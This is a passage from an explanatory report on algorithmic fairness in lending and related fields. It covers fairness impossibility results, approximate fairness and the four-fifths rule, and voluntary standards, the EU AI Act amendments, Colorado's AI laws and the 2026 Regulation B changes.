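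The lender can equalise the false positive rates at 6.7 percent if it lets another measure differ between the groups. It could keep catching 60 percent of defaulters in both groups, but then 69 percent of its refusals in group B would be correct, against 50 percent in group A. Or it could keep 50 percent of its refusals correct in both groups, but then it would catch only 27 percent of defaulters in group B and lend to many more people in that group who cannot repay.

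Chouldechova analysed COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, where 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of White defendants reoffended. With base rates that far apart, no cut-off could have given the score equal predictive value and equal error rates for both groups.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores, which avoids any dependence on a cut-off. They considered three conditions:

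- The score is calibrated within each group.
- People who will not default have the same average score in both groups.
- People who will default have the same average score in both groups.

No score can meet all three unless the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction, where every defaulter scores 100 percent and everyone else scores zero.

The short version of the proof works well with the example. If scores are calibrated, the scores in a group must add up to the number of defaulters in it. Let x be the average score of people who would repay and y the average score of people who would default. The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, so:

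900x + 100y = 100 (group A)

800x + 200y = 200 (group B)

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical, and many scores would satisfy them, including a useless one that gives everybody the base rate.

The proof applies to any method of producing the scores. A panel of well-meaning loan officers faces the same constraint as a computer, so replacing the tool with people does not remove the conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately do not recommend which condition to give up.

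Equal selection rates also conflict with the other measures. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026), a useful but imperfect score can satisfy no more than one of equal selection, equal error rates and calibration when base rates differ. Equal selection and calibration conflict because a calibrated score averages 10 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B, and so cannot have the same distribution in both.

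Smola and Smola also prove that no finite checklist of such measures can certify fairness. Whenever the two groups' data differ, a tool can pass every item and still fail some further comparison. That failure may not matter, because the proof counts any difference in averages as a violation, including many that no one would find unfair. The result is still a reason to reject a standard that treats a completed checklist as proof of fairness. Their results cover two groups and a yes-or-no outcome, and do not cover individual or causal measures.

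### How close a tool can come

The theorems concern exact equality, but few people would object if two groups had false positive rates of 6.7 and 6.9 percent. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Possibility of Fairness* that practitioners are usually content with rough equality, and that the conflict then largely disappears. They counted the mathematically possible combinations of error rates and predictive values, in steps of one percentage point. With no tolerance, 3,640 combinations satisfied all the conditions, and all of them required equal base rates. With a tolerance of ten points, 199,314 did. Combinations were also plentiful with a tolerance of five points, as long as the base rates were less than 20 points apart.

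The example lender can test this by checking whether the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the predictive value each differ by no more than five percentage points between groups. Suppose it keeps its decisions for group A unchanged and flags 200 people in group B instead of 240, correctly refusing 110 defaulters and wrongly refusing 90 people.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
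|---|---|---|---|
| Defaulters missed | 40% | 45% | 5 |
| Refusals that are correct | 50% | 55% | 5 |
| Creditworthy applicants refused | 6.7% | 11.25% | 4.6 |

The lender therefore passes, even though a creditworthy member of group B is still 1.7 times as likely to be refused as one in group A. A tolerance in percentage points allows a large relative gap when the rates are low, as they usually are in lending. Anyone who writes a tolerance into a standard has to specify whether it applies to the difference or to the ratio. The lender would probably also need a separate cut-off for each group, which could itself be disparate treatment.

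Bell and colleagues then looked for acceptable selections in real data. In a set of 30,000 Taiwanese loan customers, 21 percent of women and 24 percent of men were at risk of default. A solver found groups of customers to flag that satisfied all three conditions, whatever share of customers it had to flag. In a Bangladeshi data set on diabetes, with base rates of 90 percent for women and 45 percent for men, it succeeded only when it flagged 5 to 10 percent of patients. It found no acceptable selection for a Ukrainian language exam where the rates were 4 and 11 percent. It succeeded easily with employment data from New York, although the gap was slightly wider, with the share of people in work ranging from 42 to 50 percent across racial groups. Base rates far from 50 percent allow fewer acceptable selections, so groups at 10 and 20 percent have fewer options than groups at 40 and 50 percent.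 This is a problem for lenders, because default is rare in most portfolios.

A more serious weakness of the experiment is that the solver had access to each person's actual outcome when it chose whom to flag. The experiment therefore showed that an acceptable selection existed, but a lender has to choose before anyone has repaid or defaulted and may have no way to find that selection.

Smola and Smola give a limit that applies to any tool. For yes-or-no decisions, it reads:

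gap in selection rates + larger gap in error rates ≥ gap in base rates × (share of defaulters caught − false positive rate)

In group A, the example tool catches 60 percent of defaulters and wrongly refuses 6.7 percent of creditworthy people, a difference of 53.3 points. The groups' base rates are 10 points apart, so the gaps in selection rates and false positive rates must total at least 5.3 points for any equally informative tool. The example tool's gaps total 20.3 points (12 in selection rates and 8.3 in false positive rates), which suggests they could be much smaller. With base rates 45 points apart, as in the diabetes data, the minimum would be about 24 points. Approximate fairness between groups is therefore a reasonable aim only when their base rates are close.

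To reach this limit, Smola and Smola choose cut-offs at random, with different odds in each group. Two applicants with the same score can then get different decisions because of their group or by chance, and some people will find that harder to accept than the original gap.

Other researchers relax different assumptions. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) describes work that calibrates the scores but equalises error rates in the decisions based on them. It also constructs cases in which equal error rates and equal predictive value become compatible when people respond to the decision rule. Borrowers do respond to lending rules, for example by paying down debts before they apply, but it takes data to establish whether a given lender's borrowers respond in the way these cases require.

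### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The best-known numerical limit comes from US employment law. Four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures in 1978, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Under the text published by the EEOC (2024), enforcement agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate, but not if it is higher. An employer with a ratio below four-fifths can still defend its test by showing that it is valid for the job.

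The guidelines include exceptions that people who borrow the figure often leave out. A smaller gap can count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant, or if a recruitment drive made the pool of applicants unusual. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period.

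The rule's legal standing weakened in 2026. On 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the main US law against discrimination at work. The Justice Department said the guidelines had pressured employers to discriminate by race. An employer worried about its ratio may indeed be tempted to hire by race, as with any fixed limit on outcomes. Federal personnel rules stopped referring to the guidelines on 31 July, according to NT Lakis. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that a proposal to rescind the guidelines had gone to the White House for review. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review. The figure of 0.8 may well remain in use after the guidelines are gone, since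 fairness audits now apply it in areas unrelated to employment.

The four-fifths rule measures the size of a gap, while a test of statistical significance measures how easily chance could have produced it if both groups had the same prospects. US courts have used both, and the results often disagree. The following table compares three lenders, including the one from the worked example.

| Lender | Approved in group A | Approved in group B | Selection ratio | 95% confidence interval for the ratio | Probability of so large a gap by chance |
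|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 0.73 | 0.46 to 1.17 | About 1 in 3 |
| Worked example | 880 of 1,000 | 760 of 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.83 to 0.90 | Below 1 in a billion |
| Large | 35,000 of 50,000 | 34,000 of 50,000 | 0.97 | 0.96 to 0.98 | Below 1 in a billion |

The small lender fails the four-fifths rule because of a gap of four people, which could easily be luck. The large lender passes, although its gap is almost certainly real and amounts to 1,000 fewer loans for group B. Someone has to judge whether that gap is serious, because a significance test doesn't measure seriousness and, with enough applicants, will detect even a trivial gap.

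A significance test can also easily miss discrimination by small lenders. The small lender's result is compatible with a ratio of 0.46, which would mean that group B's chances were less than half of group A's. If the lender did discriminate, it could pass a yearly significance test for a long time. A finding of "no significant difference" should therefore never count as proof of fairness on its own. The tests Ferrara recommends show this limitation by reporting the smallest gap they could have detected.

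The confidence interval seems the most useful of these figures because it gives both the size of the gap and the uncertainty. A standard could set a limit and require the whole interval to lie above it. With a limit of 0.8, the lender in the worked example would pass and the small lender would fail, but the small lender could pool several years of applications. However, this approach puts the burden of proof on the lender, and some small lenders would never have enough applicants to meet it.

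The result also depends on whether the test compares approvals or refusals, as in *Seymour-Smith*. A lender that approves 98 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B passes with an approval ratio of 0.82, although it refuses members of group B ten times as often.

### Equality by making one group worse off

A requirement of equal rates does not specify what the rates should be. The lender in the example could equalise its false positive rates by refusing about 79 of the 880 approved applicants in group A, chosen at random. Around 75 of these would have repaid, so the false positive rate in group A would rise to 15 percent, the same as in group B. This levelling down would benefit nobody in group B, but a test for equal false positive rates cannot distinguish it from a real improvement.

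No lender would do this so crudely, but common methods for making tools fair can have a similar effect. Smola and Smola calculated the most informative decisions that have exactly equal error rates across groups, using the COMPAS data and two data sets on income, each split at random in ten ways. In all 30 cases, the group that was harder to predict did exactly as well as under the best ordinary cut-off for that group alone, so requiring equality did not help it. The tool made the error rates equal by making less accurate decisions about the group that was easier to predict.

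The objection is strongest when nobody receives what the better-off group loses, and weaker when a benefit is scarce. For example, a hospital with a fixed number of places in a care programme can admit more of the sickest Black patients only by admitting fewer healthier White patients. Those White patients are worse off, but the places go to people who need them more. A lender forced to treat both groups equally badly will refuse creditworthy applicants until it improves its tool, although a defender of strict equality might argue that losing money gives it a reason to do so.

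One remedy is to set a minimum level of performance for every group, instead of, or as well as, a limit on the gap between them:

FPR ≤ c, in every group

With c at 10 percent, group A passes at 6.7 percent and group B fails at 15 percent. Making group A worse off no longer helps, so the lender has to reduce wrongful refusals in group B from 120 to 80. If it still catches 60 percent of defaulters there, the share of its refusals that are correct must rise from 50 to 60 percent. This probably requires better information about group B, and Blattner and Nelson's findings suggest starting with fuller credit records.

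A lender can quickly reduce wrongful refusals in group B by flagging fewer people, but it then approves more people who will default. A standard that limits one kind of error therefore needs to limit the other too, in this case the share of defaulters the tool misses. If the two limits are too strict for the available data, no cut-off will satisfy both, and the lender may stop serving the group.

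Minimum levels also permit large gaps between groups. A lender that wrongly refuses 1 percent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 9 percent in group B meets the 10 percent limit. People who value equality for its own sake will want a limit on the gap too, though those who care mainly about how badly off people are may not. A standard with both limits could require the lender to narrow the gap by improving results for group B, and to explain any change that makes results worse for group A.

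## General standards and cross-sector laws

The main general standards on AI bias let the organisation that builds or uses a tool decide how to measure bias and what limits to set. They set no limits of their own on selection ratios, error rates or gaps between groups, and mostly regulate how the organisation makes and records its choices. The cross-sector laws do much the same.

Six documents come up most often, and all are voluntary. ISO and IEC wrote three of them. IEEE, an international association of engineers that publishes standards, wrote one. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US agency that develops measurement methods for industry, wrote the other two.

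| Document | What the organisation must examine | Measure | Limit | How it shows compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) | Nothing, since it only gives information | Describes several, requires none | None | Not possible |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (2024) | Its data, and the tool's results for groups at risk | Its own choice, with error rates as an example | Its own choice, made before testing | Its own records, which a customer or auditor may check |
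| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Its procedures for managing AI, including how it assesses effects on people | None | None | A certificate from an outside auditor |
| IEEE 7003-2024 | Its data, the people affected and the risks of bias throughout the tool's life | Its own choice | Its own choice | A running record called a bias profile |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Fairness and bias, among other risks | Its own choice | Its own choice | Self-assessment, with no certificate |
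| NIST Special Publication 1270 (2022) | Nothing, since it only gives information | None required | None | Not possible |

### What the voluntary documents require

TR 24027 describes measures such as equal selection rates and equalised odds but does not recommend one over the others. CEN and CENELEC, two of the EU's three recognised standards bodies, adopted it as a European document in December 2023 (CEN-CENELEC, *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023*, 2023).

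TS 12791 builds on that report and adds requirements. It is a technical specification, a form that ISO and IEC use when a subject is too unsettled for a full standard. ISO/IEC (2024) wrote it for tools that sort cases into classes or predict a number, which covers both credit scores and hospital risk scores. An organisation that follows it must:

- identify the people whom bias in the tool could affect, and consider at-risk groups even if the data do not label them;
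- use representative data to test performance;
- decide before the evaluation how much error it will tolerate, and justify the decision in writing;
- tell the relevant stakeholders if the tool is more often correct for one group than another, and explain the difference;
- name the stakeholders who took part in the decision, who must then indicate whether they are satisfied with the tool.

The acceptance criteria must be testable, and any criterion about the tool's output must be numerical. The specification gives a maximum false positive or false negative rate as an example. Such a limit is similar to the minimum level of performance discussed in the previous section, except that the organisation sets the figure.

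The example lender, with false positive rates of 6.7 and 15 percent, could set a limit of 20 percent, attribute the gap to the groups' different default rates, and comply. But it would have to choose the limit before seeing the results and disclose the gap to relevant stakeholders. Rejected applicants have the strongest interest in the figures, but a lender deciding who counts as a relevant stakeholder might think first of its own managers and its regulator.

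Some of the less prominent requirements may do more good than the numerical ones. Where appropriate, an organisation must consider whether the label in its data stands in for something it cannot observe, and what harm this could cause. Asking this might have led the makers of the hospital tool to notice that they were using spending to measure illness. The specification also requires producers to tell buyers about features of a tool that can affect bias, and to justify anything they withhold. Test results are optional, so a hospital could receive a full description of a score's design and still not know how it performs for Black patients.

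ISO/IEC 42001 is a management system standard, so it covers the organisation and not its tools. An organisation that follows it must, among other things, assess the risks of its AI systems and their possible effects on people.

IEEE 7003-2024 centres on the bias profile, a record that an organisation keeps from the first design decisions until it retires the tool. The standard also gives criteria for choosing data for bias checks and guidance on stating the conditions for which the developers designed and validated an algorithm. That guidance would help a hospital considering a score built from another hospital's patient data.

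NIST's framework divides risk management into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. The "measure" function includes evaluating fairness and bias and documenting the results. The framework explicitly leaves each organisation to decide how much risk to accept. Special Publication 1270, the source of much of the framework's approach to bias, distinguishes statistical bias, human bias and systemic bias, which arises from the practices of institutions. It warns that developers who look only at statistics will miss the other two. In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework, so its treatment of bias may change.

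A lender that follows any of these documents carefully will probably learn something useful about its tool. But the documents do little to help an outsider compare lenders, because two lenders can comply with TS 12791 using different measures, groups and limits.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The AI Act turns several of these practices into legal duties for high-risk systems. Systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk under point 5(b) of Annex III (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, *AI Agents Under EU Law*, 2026). The Act's recitals explain that a credit score can decide whether someone gets a loan, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and that a biased score can continue old patterns of discrimination. The Act makes an exception for tools that detect financial fraud. Annex III also covers tools that assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance, but not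 for car or home insurance.

Article 10 requires a provider to examine its training, validation and test data for biases that could harm people's health or safety, affect their fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. The provider must then take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative of the people the tool will score, and as free of errors as possible. The Act does not define "sufficiently" or specify a test for it.

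Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life. In its request for standards, the Commission explained that accuracy here means the system's ability to do the task it was designed for, and warned against confusing it with the statistical measure of the same name. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues show why the distinction matters, using a skin cancer app with a claimed accuracy of 99.8 percent. Melanoma is so rare that an app that always returned "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population. Similarly, a lender with few defaults could report high accuracy for a tool that never predicted one.

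The Act also tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks for measuring accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues could not establish whether anyone was developing them.

Neither article expressly requires a provider to compare approval rates. A lender must report its tool's accuracy for particular groups, which should reveal large differences in error rates. A tool that predicts default equally well for everyone but approves far fewer people from one group could satisfy both articles, although it might still breach EU discrimination law.

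Article 27 requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. These deployers are public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A bank would describe how and how often it will use the tool, which groups the tool could affect, what harm they could suffer, who will oversee it, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. It then notifies the supervisory authority. The article requires no measurement, so a bank could complete the assessment without calculating any statistics on its applicants. The details may depend on the official questionnaire. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment* invited comments on a draft of it.

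Providers usually assess whether their own high-risk systems comply and keep technical documentation to prove it. Some systems, including many medical devices, need an outside assessor. National authorities supervise high-risk systems once they are on the market.

### The 2026 amendments

None of these duties applied to credit scoring as of December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The amending regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later. It sets two new dates:

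- 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, including credit scoring.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

The Commission had proposed that the duties start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. The Council and the European Parliament rejected this and chose fixed dates, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains. Companies now know when the duties begin, but they may have to comply before there is a standard to follow.

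The amendments also clarify that a provider that lawfully sells at least one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling the same model afterwards without new obligations, as long as the design does not change. A significant change triggers the full requirements, which may discourage some improvements. For example, a provider that discovers a bias in an old scorecard in 2028 would have to meet all of the Act's requirements if it redesigned the scorecard, but possibly none of them if it left the scorecard unchanged.

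The new Article 4a addresses the compliance officer's lack of data on ethnicity. EU privacy law gives special protection to data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things, though not to data on sex or age. Article 4a lets providers of high-risk systems use the specially protected data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary and they meet several conditions:

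- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- The provider limits reuse of the data and protects them with up-to-date security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms in place of names.
- It controls and documents who has access, and does not pass the data to other parties.
- It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended.
- Its records explain why it needed the data.

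The Commission's proposal required only that the use be "necessary", but the Council and Parliament both insisted on strict necessity. The article also covers deployers, and providers of systems that are not high-risk, if they need the data to address bias that threatens health, safety or fundamental rights or could lead to unlawful discrimination.

DLA Piper sees Article 4a as a clearer route to testing credit scores, insurance prices and the tools that hospitals use to prioritise patients. A lender with reliable data on ethnicity will find it easier to justify a test. But the article does not require anyone to test for bias or require applicants to reveal their ethnicity. Its conditions may also make results harder to verify. On a strict reading, a lender could not give the data to an independent auditor, and nobody could repeat the analysis after the data were deleted.

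### How the EU makes a harmonised standard

The Act leaves words such as "appropriate" and "sufficiently" to harmonised standards. The European Commission described how it obtains them in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. Other documents from the standards bodies fill in the details of the public enquiry:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a formal request. It asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in 2023 and amended the request in 2025. The request covers the Act's rules on data, accuracy and human oversight, among others.
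2. A committee called JTC 21 writes the drafts. National standards bodies appoint its experts. Seven Commission officials follow the work and advise on the law, but they neither vote nor write the text.
3. The draft goes to a public enquiry. For the quality-management standard, countries had 12 weeks to vote and comment, according to Smith, in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. Anyone in a participating country can comment, even without belonging to the national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains.
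4. The committee deals with the comments, and the national bodies normally hold a final vote.
5. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law. If satisfied, it publishes a reference in the Official Journal, and from then on anyone who follows the standard benefits from the presumption of compliance. Member states and the European Parliament can still object.

The Commission's checklist for the last step is more demanding than the voluntary documents. A standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices, its tests should be reproducible, and its requirements should concern the product rather than the company's skills or resources. TS 12791 would have difficulty meeting the first criterion because it lets each organisation choose its own limit. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that there is no scientific agreement on acceptable error rates across so many uses.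 A bias standard has the same problem. The Commission may find it too vague if it leaves the limits open, but any limits it sets will be wrong for many of the tools it covers.

The Commission has ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 as proof of compliance with the Act's rules on quality management because the two documents treat risk differently and have different aims. Broadly, ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage uncertainty about its own objectives, whereas the Act addresses harm to people. CEN and CENELEC were considering ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in early 2026, but not as a harmonised one, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Certification to ISO/IEC 42001 therefore gives a provider no presumption of compliance with the Act.

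### The drafts on bias and data

Two of the standards JTC 21 is writing matter most for bias. The first, prEN 18283 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard), sets out concepts, measures and requirements for assessing and treating bias. It covers bias in any data used to build or assess a system, and bias from the design of the algorithm. The second, prEN 18284, covers how to create and manage datasets. ETUC reports that it will define metrics and methods for judging whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. It could therefore help define the Act's phrase "sufficiently representative".

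The published scope of the bias draft may have a weakness. The official summary in StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems* includes bias that is "unwanted" by the provider and the deployer under their own specification of the system. If the hospital tool's specification had mentioned only spending, its provider might have argued that the tool contained no unwanted bias. The summary also places the standard in the context of the AI Act, which protects fundamental rights whatever a provider wants, and the full text may close the gap. The summary does not mention bias that arises when staff misread or misuse a score.

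Nannini and colleagues report that the contents of both drafts were still confidential in early 2026. The committee had reviewed them at a three-day workshop in Delft in January and aimed to send them to the Commission by 15 June. Both were still under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. DIN, the German standards body, lists an English draft of prEN 18283 dated November 2026, which suggests that the public enquiry had begun or was close. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that a related draft on risk management had gone to enquiry in May.

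As of early December 2026, a lender could not yet use either standard to prove compliance. The Official Journal did not cite its first harmonised standard on quality management for high-risk AI, EN 18286, until October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. That standard took almost a year from the start of its enquiry to citation. At the enquiry, it drew 1,288 comments and failed to win enough support from national bodies. If the bias standard entered its enquiry in November 2026 and took as long, the Official Journal would cite it only weeks before the Act's duties begin for lenders.

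The European draft standard on bias could move faster, because CEN and CENELEC have shortened the procedure for their most delayed AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* explains that in October 2025 they had a small group of experts finish six of the drafts, and decided to skip the final vote on a standard if its public enquiry went well. The law firm CMS says the fast-tracked drafts include work on datasets and bias. It reports that supporters think the plan balances urgency with openness because the public enquiry remains, while critics say a smaller drafting group weakens the principle of consensus. If the final vote is skipped, the committee will deal with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so the bias draft might become a harmonised standard unchanged even if a patients' group found a serious flaw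 in it.

### Who should decide what counts as bias?

In *Standardised bias?*, Davis and Schmidt (2025) object that the Act leaves difficult value questions to bodies with mainly technical expertise. They describe a dilemma that other scholars have also raised. A standards committee can settle these questions itself, although it arguably lacks the legitimacy, or it can seek consensus among groups with conflicting interests, which may be impossible. They add that TS 12791 and an earlier European report on data avoid the question of what bias is. Europe has one advantage over ISO, because EU fundamental rights provide some common ground and the committee does not need worldwide agreement.

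The committee's composition has also been controversial. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated its work. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, the clients of any consultants among them, and the committee's minutes and working documents. It relied partly on the European Court of Justice's rulings in *James Elliott Construction* (2016), which treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), which recognised an overriding public interest in access to them.

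The Commission replied in February 2026 that it supervises the process and can refuse a finished standard, but cannot rewrite the technical content. It argued that a draft has no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts and minutes, and that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It also said it could not disclose the experts' employers because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert. The Commission considers it natural for companies to have a central role, since they have the technical knowledge and will be the main users of the standards.

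On the balance of membership, the Commission cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Only 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded, and ETUC, the trade union confederation that leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, cautions that they may not be representative. Membership numbers are also a poor measure of influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, while the Commission acknowledges that consumer groups and unions struggle with the cost and length of the process. The EU helps fund their work on standards of every kind, giving an average of €1.37 million a year to ANEC, which represents consumers, and €366,000 to ETUC.

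The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring and its efforts to include different groups, but she considered the lack of transparency unresolved. In an April 2026 letter, she noted that the Court had not decided whether the public interest in disclosure might also cover minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*). She closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). Two days later, she announced that she had asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

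Publishing affiliations and minutes would cost little and would let outsiders check the claim of domination, which neither side can currently prove. It would not answer Davis and Schmidt's objection, because even a fully transparent committee would still decide how much inequality is acceptable. A purely procedural standard leaves that decision to each provider, which has less claim to speak for loan applicants or patients than a committee that includes unions and consumer groups. Parliament and the Council have the best claim to set limits, but they chose not to. Davis and Schmidt concede that this choice is easier to criticise than to improve on within the Act's framework.

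### Colorado's two AI laws

Colorado's legislature passed its first general AI law, SB 24-205, in 2024 and replaced it two years later. The 2024 law required developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination" in important decisions about lending, insurance, health care, employment, housing and several other fields. It defined the term as unlawful differential treatment or impact based on a protected characteristic, so the duty extended to unintended harm.

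A deployer had to run a risk-management programme, assess each system's impact every year, and tell people when it used AI to make an important decision about them. The law set no measure of bias and no limit on it. It gave some of the voluntary documents legal weight, because a company that found and corrected a violation could defend itself by showing that it also followed NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. Insurers could meet the law's requirements by complying with Colorado's separate insurance rules on AI.

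Governor Jared Polis signed the law in May 2024, but in his signing letter he objected that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent, and he worried about the burden on developers. The legislature later postponed the start from February to June 2026. In a December 2025 executive order, the president criticised the law by name, saying it might force AI models to produce false results to avoid a differential impact on protected groups.

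SB 26-189 drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It relies instead on disclosure and human review, from 1 January 2027.

One argument for the change is that it gives companies more certainty. A lender could assess its scorecard every year and still not know whether it had taken reasonable care, because the law did not specify how large a gap was acceptable or which measure to use. Small companies would have found this hardest. A duty to inform people is much easier to follow and enforce, because an official can check whether a lender sent a notice without settling a dispute about fairness measures. Existing laws against discrimination still apply to decisions made with AI.

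The executive order's complaint is less convincing as a reading of the 2024 law, which prohibited only unlawful differential impact. Discrimination law usually allows a practice that has sufficient justification, so a lender would not have needed to falsify an accurate and justified score. It might still have lowered its standards for one group because it could not be sure what a court would accept.

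The case against the change is that disclosure and review work one person at a time, while bias usually shows up only across many people. A rejected applicant may learn that a tool scored her and ask a loan officer to look again, and the officer may find that the tool used her records correctly. But neither of them can tell from her file alone that the lender refuses creditworthy people in her group twice as often as those in another group.

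The yearly impact assessments were the part of the 2024 law most likely to reveal such a pattern, although a company could have done them badly. The legislature could have removed the open-ended duty of care but kept the assessments and specified which figures companies must report. That would have addressed much of the objection about uncertainty, but companies would have had to produce evidence that others could use against them in court.

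## Rules for lending and insurance

Long before Colorado wrote its AI laws, US lending law let people challenge a lender's policy for its effects across many applicants, whatever the lender had intended. These claims had been available for almost fifty years when the CFPB removed them from its rules under the main federal lending statute in July 2026. But insurance regulators in New York and Colorado have issued or drafted tests that resemble the one the CFPB dropped.

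### The three-step test

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status, and Congress added race, age and other characteristics in 1976. The method for proving discrimination without intent came from employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma and passing test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black than White workers, and the company could not show that they were closely related to the work. The Supreme Court ruled against the company without finding any intent to discriminate.

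The Federal Reserve, which then wrote the rules for the Act, applied the same idea to lending in 1977 and called it the "effects test". In 1994 the Justice Department and seven other federal bodies accepted such claims in a joint policy statement, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). The test has three steps:

1. The person bringing the claim shows that a neutral-looking policy disproportionately harms a protected group.
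2. The lender shows that the policy meets a legitimate business need.
3. The claimant can still win by showing that the lender could reasonably meet that need as well with a smaller disparity. Such a substitute is a less discriminatory alternative.

The official commentary on Regulation B used to give the example of a lender that required a minimum income for an overdraft. The requirement might exclude more women than men, but the lender could probably keep it if income predicted repayment at that level of credit.

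The example lender from earlier, which approves 88 percent of group A and 76 percent of group B, would probably lose at the first step, because chance cannot explain so large a gap among 2,000 applicants. It would answer that its tool predicts default. Suppose its developers find that dropping one input raises group B's approval rate to 79 percent without changing group A's. The tool would then catch 177 of the 300 likely defaulters instead of 180. The lender would make 30 more loans, and 27 of those borrowers would repay. A claimant would say that the new tool works as well as the old one, while the lender would point to the three extra defaults. Regulation B never set a figure for how much accuracy a lender had to give up.

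The test also set no limit on the size of the disparity. A lender with a large disparity complied with the law if it had a good reason and no better alternative. Lenders therefore needed evidence about their choice of model, a choice that most of the general AI standards leave to the organisation.

### The 2026 change to Regulation B

The CFPB published its amendments on 22 April 2026, and they took effect on 21 July. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments it received were opposed, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, but it adopted the rule as proposed. The amended rule no longer recognises the effects test. It prohibits a neutral criterion only if the criterion works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour people on that basis.

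The CFPB based the change mainly on the wording of the statute. It argued that the Supreme Court decides law by law whether disparate-impact claims are available, and looks for words about the effects of an action. The main provisions in the argument are these:

| Provision | Key words | Does it cover disparate impact? |
|---|---|---|
| Title VII, section 703(a)(2) (employment) | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (1971) |
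| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 4(a)(2) | "otherwise adversely affect" | Yes (2005) |
| Age Discrimination in Employment Act, section 4(a)(1) | "otherwise discriminate against" | No (2005) |
| Fair Housing Act, section 804(a) (sales and rentals) | "otherwise make unavailable" | Yes (2015) |
| Fair Housing Act, section 805(a) (mortgages and similar transactions) | "discriminate against any person" | Yes (2015) |
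| Equal Credit Opportunity Act, section 701(a) | "discriminate against any applicant" | The Supreme Court has not decided |

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other protected characteristics. The CFPB reads this as a plain ban on treating people differently because of those characteristics. It gives little weight to the Federal Reserve's 1977 view because the Federal Reserve relied on congressional committee reports rather than the text of the Act.

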